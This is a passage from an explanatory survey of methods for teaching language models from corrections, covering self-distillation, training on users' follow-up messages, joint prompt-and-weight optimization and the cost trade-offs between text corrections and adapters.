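Models trained on the written lessons did better than models given the lessons as text. But the trained models also practiced on positions from at least 1,280 recorded games, so they had more to learn from than the lessons. The puzzles were also tiny. Frozen Lake, for example, had a three-by-three grid with two holes. The written lessons were still necessary, since training on raw records of Sokoban games raised the success rate only from 7.5 to 7.8 percent.

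Self-distillation can fail to correct a model on problems it never solves. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, selected mathematics problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts. A hint helped the teacher considerably, but a student trained on its own answers barely improved, because the teacher could evaluate only what the student wrote, and the student never wrote the beginning of a correct solution. Training the student on the teacher's answers worked much better for these problems.

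People often correct a model because it never does what they want unprompted. The arbitrary code comment in McMillan's experiment is an example, but it is short, and Hao and colleagues found that models learn short answers sooner. In their remedy, the teacher rewrites only the faulty part of the student's answer, and the student is trained on that part. This beat the strongest competing methods by 2.65 to 7.46 percent across mathematics, programming and two sets of agent tasks.

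Training on the teacher's full answers can also damage other abilities. In one of Dong and colleagues' experiments, it lowered a model's score on an instruction-following test, while training on the model's own answers barely changed the score.

### Training on users' follow-up messages

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the written lesson and train directly on what users type next. For example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user writes, "I said YES or NO only." The method computes the probability of each token in the reply twice, once from the conversation x before the reply and once with the user's later message o added. The training signal for a token is

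A = log [p(token | x, o) / p(token | x)].

Suppose the token "water" had a probability of 0.50 originally and 0.05 when the context includes the complaint. Then A = log 0.1 ≈ −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the user changes the subject instead, the two probabilities are almost equal and training has little effect.

The researchers applied this to about 14,000 real conversations, selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3 8B improved on all five main measures. Its score rose from 83.9 to 85.0 percent on a test of following instructions and from 14.0 to 15.5 on a set of difficult prompts, mainly in mathematics and programming. The smaller Qwen3 4B improved much more on a general test of response quality, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the difficult prompts. With randomly chosen conversations, the 8B model's gains were smaller and its score on the difficult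 prompts fell slightly. These benchmarks measure general quality, not whether the model stopped making the mistakes users had complained about.

In a separate experiment, a simulated user wanted concise, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85 percent of the time. After 200 interactions, the figure was above 95 percent, which matched or exceeded the result of putting a full description of the user's preferences in the prompt. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, further training reversed the model's behavior. But the same model simulated the user and judged the answers. A description in the prompt would also have taken effect on the first request, without any training.

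Training one shared model on everyone's messages could spread one user's tastes to everybody. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method also cannot distinguish a useful complaint from an attempt to make the model misbehave. Separate adapters would contain both problems but would require training one for each user.

### Updating the prompt and the weights together

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, use text and training at the same time. They call the prompt "fast weights" because it is easy to change, and the model's actual weights "slow weights". Their method repeats four steps:

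1. GEPA revises a pool of four or eight prompts, using the text of the current model's attempts and information about its errors.
2. The model attempts each training problem eight times, with the attempts divided equally among the prompts.
3. A program scores the attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely. It compares all eight attempts at a problem, whichever prompt produced them.
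4. After six such updates to the weights, GEPA revises the prompts again to suit the changed model.

The table compares this with other ways of training Qwen3 8B. In HoVer-hard, the model writes searches to find the evidence for a claim, and in CodeIO it predicts a program's output.

| Method | HoVer-hard | CodeIO |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompt | 2.6% | 22.8% |
| Optimized prompt only | 10.1% | 30.2% |
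| Reinforcement learning only | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| Prompt optimized once, then reinforcement learning | 19.3% | 41.5% |
| Prompt and weights updated together | 22.9% | 43.7% |

Reinforcement learning clearly beat the optimized prompt here, unlike in most of Agrawal and colleagues' tests of GEPA. The extra training probably explains much of the difference. The CodeIO result above came after 1,100 updates with 256 runs each, or about 282,000 runs, nearly 12 times as many as in those tests.

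Optimizing the prompt before reinforcement learning did not improve on reinforcement learning alone, even when GEPA got as much computation as it used in the combined method. After 300 updates on HoVer-hard, the model had reached 18.5 percent with that budget and 18.7 percent with the ordinary one. Optimizing the prompt after training helped more. In a separate evaluation on 221 problems, it raised the trained model's score from 16.4 to 19.3 percent. The combined method scored 21.2 percent, a difference of only about four problems.

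The combined method also needed fewer runs to match reinforcement learning's best score. It needed about half as many on HoVer-hard and CodeIO, but only 16 percent fewer in mathematics. Each update on CodeIO took about twice as long before the researchers found a way to reuse some of GEPA's runs.

The prompt and the weights came to depend on each other. On CodeIO, the jointly trained model scored 43.1 percent with its prompt and 25.1 percent without it. A model trained only by reinforcement learning scored 38.1 percent. Editing or deleting a prompt that developed alongside the weights could therefore lose most of the improvement.

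The combined method kept the model's output probabilities up to 70 percent closer to those of the original model, which Tiwari and colleagues link to less forgetting. They then trained models on HoVer, CodeIO and physics questions in turn. Accuracy on HoVer stayed between 44 and 46 percent with all the methods, so the experiment shows no difference in forgetting.

The methods did differ in how well they learned the second task. Reinforcement learning alone reached 20.4 percent on CodeIO, and mixing in old examples or penalizing changes to the model did not help. Optimizing the prompt once at the start of each task raised the score to 34.2 percent, and continuing to update it brought the score to 40.6 percent. In another test, a model that had first learned mathematics by reinforcement learning alone fell to about zero on HoVer-hard and never recovered. A model trained by the combined method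 learned the new task almost as well as the original model.

These experiments show how a model can learn a skill partly through text and partly through changes to its weights. Because the feedback came from automatic scoring, they do not test how well the method would learn from a handful of users' corrections.

### What a correction costs

A correction saved as text can take effect on the next call, but the system has to process it again on every call that includes it. Training takes more computation and time at the start. Dennis and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours per project on an A100, a data-center processor, or 8.2 hours on a consumer graphics card. Suri and Manocha's network makes an adapter in one pass, but a developer first has to train the network on many synthetic histories.

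Let F be the cost of one training update, t the number of tokens of correction text in each call, p the price per token, and h any extra cost per call of running a custom adapter. Training pays for itself after

n = F / (tp − h)

calls, provided that tp is larger than h. Suppose a user has 50 corrections of 40 tokens each, input costs $1 per million tokens, and the adapter costs nothing extra to run. The text then costs $0.002 per call. Dennis and colleagues estimate about $5 for a night's update, so training pays for itself after 5 / 0.002 = 2,500 calls. The table changes one assumption at a time:

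| Assumption changed | Cost of text per call | Cost of update | Calls to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.0020 | $5 | 2,500 |
| Reused text costs a tenth as much | $0.0002 | $5 | 25,000 |
| Retrieval supplies only 5 of the 50 corrections | $0.0002 | $5 | 25,000 |
| Re-testing adds $20 | $0.0020 | $25 | 12,500 |

With nightly training, the user would have to make this many calls every day. An agent that calls the model 50 times per task would need to complete 50 tasks a day to reach even the first threshold. A company with 1,000 employees who each make 50 calls a day would pass every threshold in the table with one shared adapter, but each employee would also get everyone else's corrections.

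The $5 estimate also looks low. If the 18,000 training exchanges average 100 tokens each and cost $15 per million tokens to generate, generating them costs $27 before any training. Generating exchanges only for the day's new items would cost less.

Re-testing is hard to avoid because training an adapter can damage unrelated abilities, and a developer can't tell in advance how badly. In one run in *When to Adapt* (2026), training an adapter to classify news articles lowered a model's score on a programming test from 66.8 to 39.4 percent. Six runs on medical questions lowered it by only 2 to 5 percent of its original value. Dennis and colleagues did not test whether their adapters had damaged general knowledge, programming ability or safety behavior. With nightly updates, someone would have to repeat such tests for every user.

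### Text first, then weights

A system could keep each correction as text and train only those that prove stable into the weights. Tiwari and colleagues argue for a similar division, keeping specific or fast-changing information in text and lasting behavior in weights. Users would get each correction immediately, and a false one, like the note about hmac.new(), might be discovered before training spread it over many examples.

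The best candidates for training into weights would be corrections that apply to almost every task and rarely change, such as "Clean up temporary files before finishing." Kept as text, they add the most tokens because every call has to include them, and similarity search often misses them. A note that the API tests need a local Redis database takes little compute to retrieve and may soon be out of date, so it should stay as text.

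Dong and colleagues' results support writing lessons down first and then training them into the weights, which worked better than keeping them in the context. But none of these studies compared training in every correction with training in only the stable ones, so the benefit of waiting is untested. Stability is also hard to judge. A correction that nobody has withdrawn may never have applied, so a system should count how often each correction applied and helped.

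Training a text correction into the weights may not preserve its full benefit either. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a model only to imitate itself with an optimized prompt, it did better than the prompt alone but leveled off well below the combined method. Later updates could also erase earlier ones. *EVAF* (2026) tries to limit this loss by training on four selected items at a time, mixing in four older inputs and penalizing large changes to the adapter.

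Before removing a correction from the context, a developer should check that the trained model still applies it when prompts are reworded, and doesn't apply it to similar cases it wasn't meant to cover. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) found that edits to a model's weights can appear successful without replacing the model's earlier knowledge, and that contrary text in the context easily overrides them. This could help a user who changes their mind, because a new written correction may override the trained one immediately, but a misleading web page could also override it.

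The system should also keep the original text of the corrections outside the context, so that a developer can retrain the adapter if someone withdraws one. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) treats a plan for undoing changes as part of what makes an adapter a memory system.
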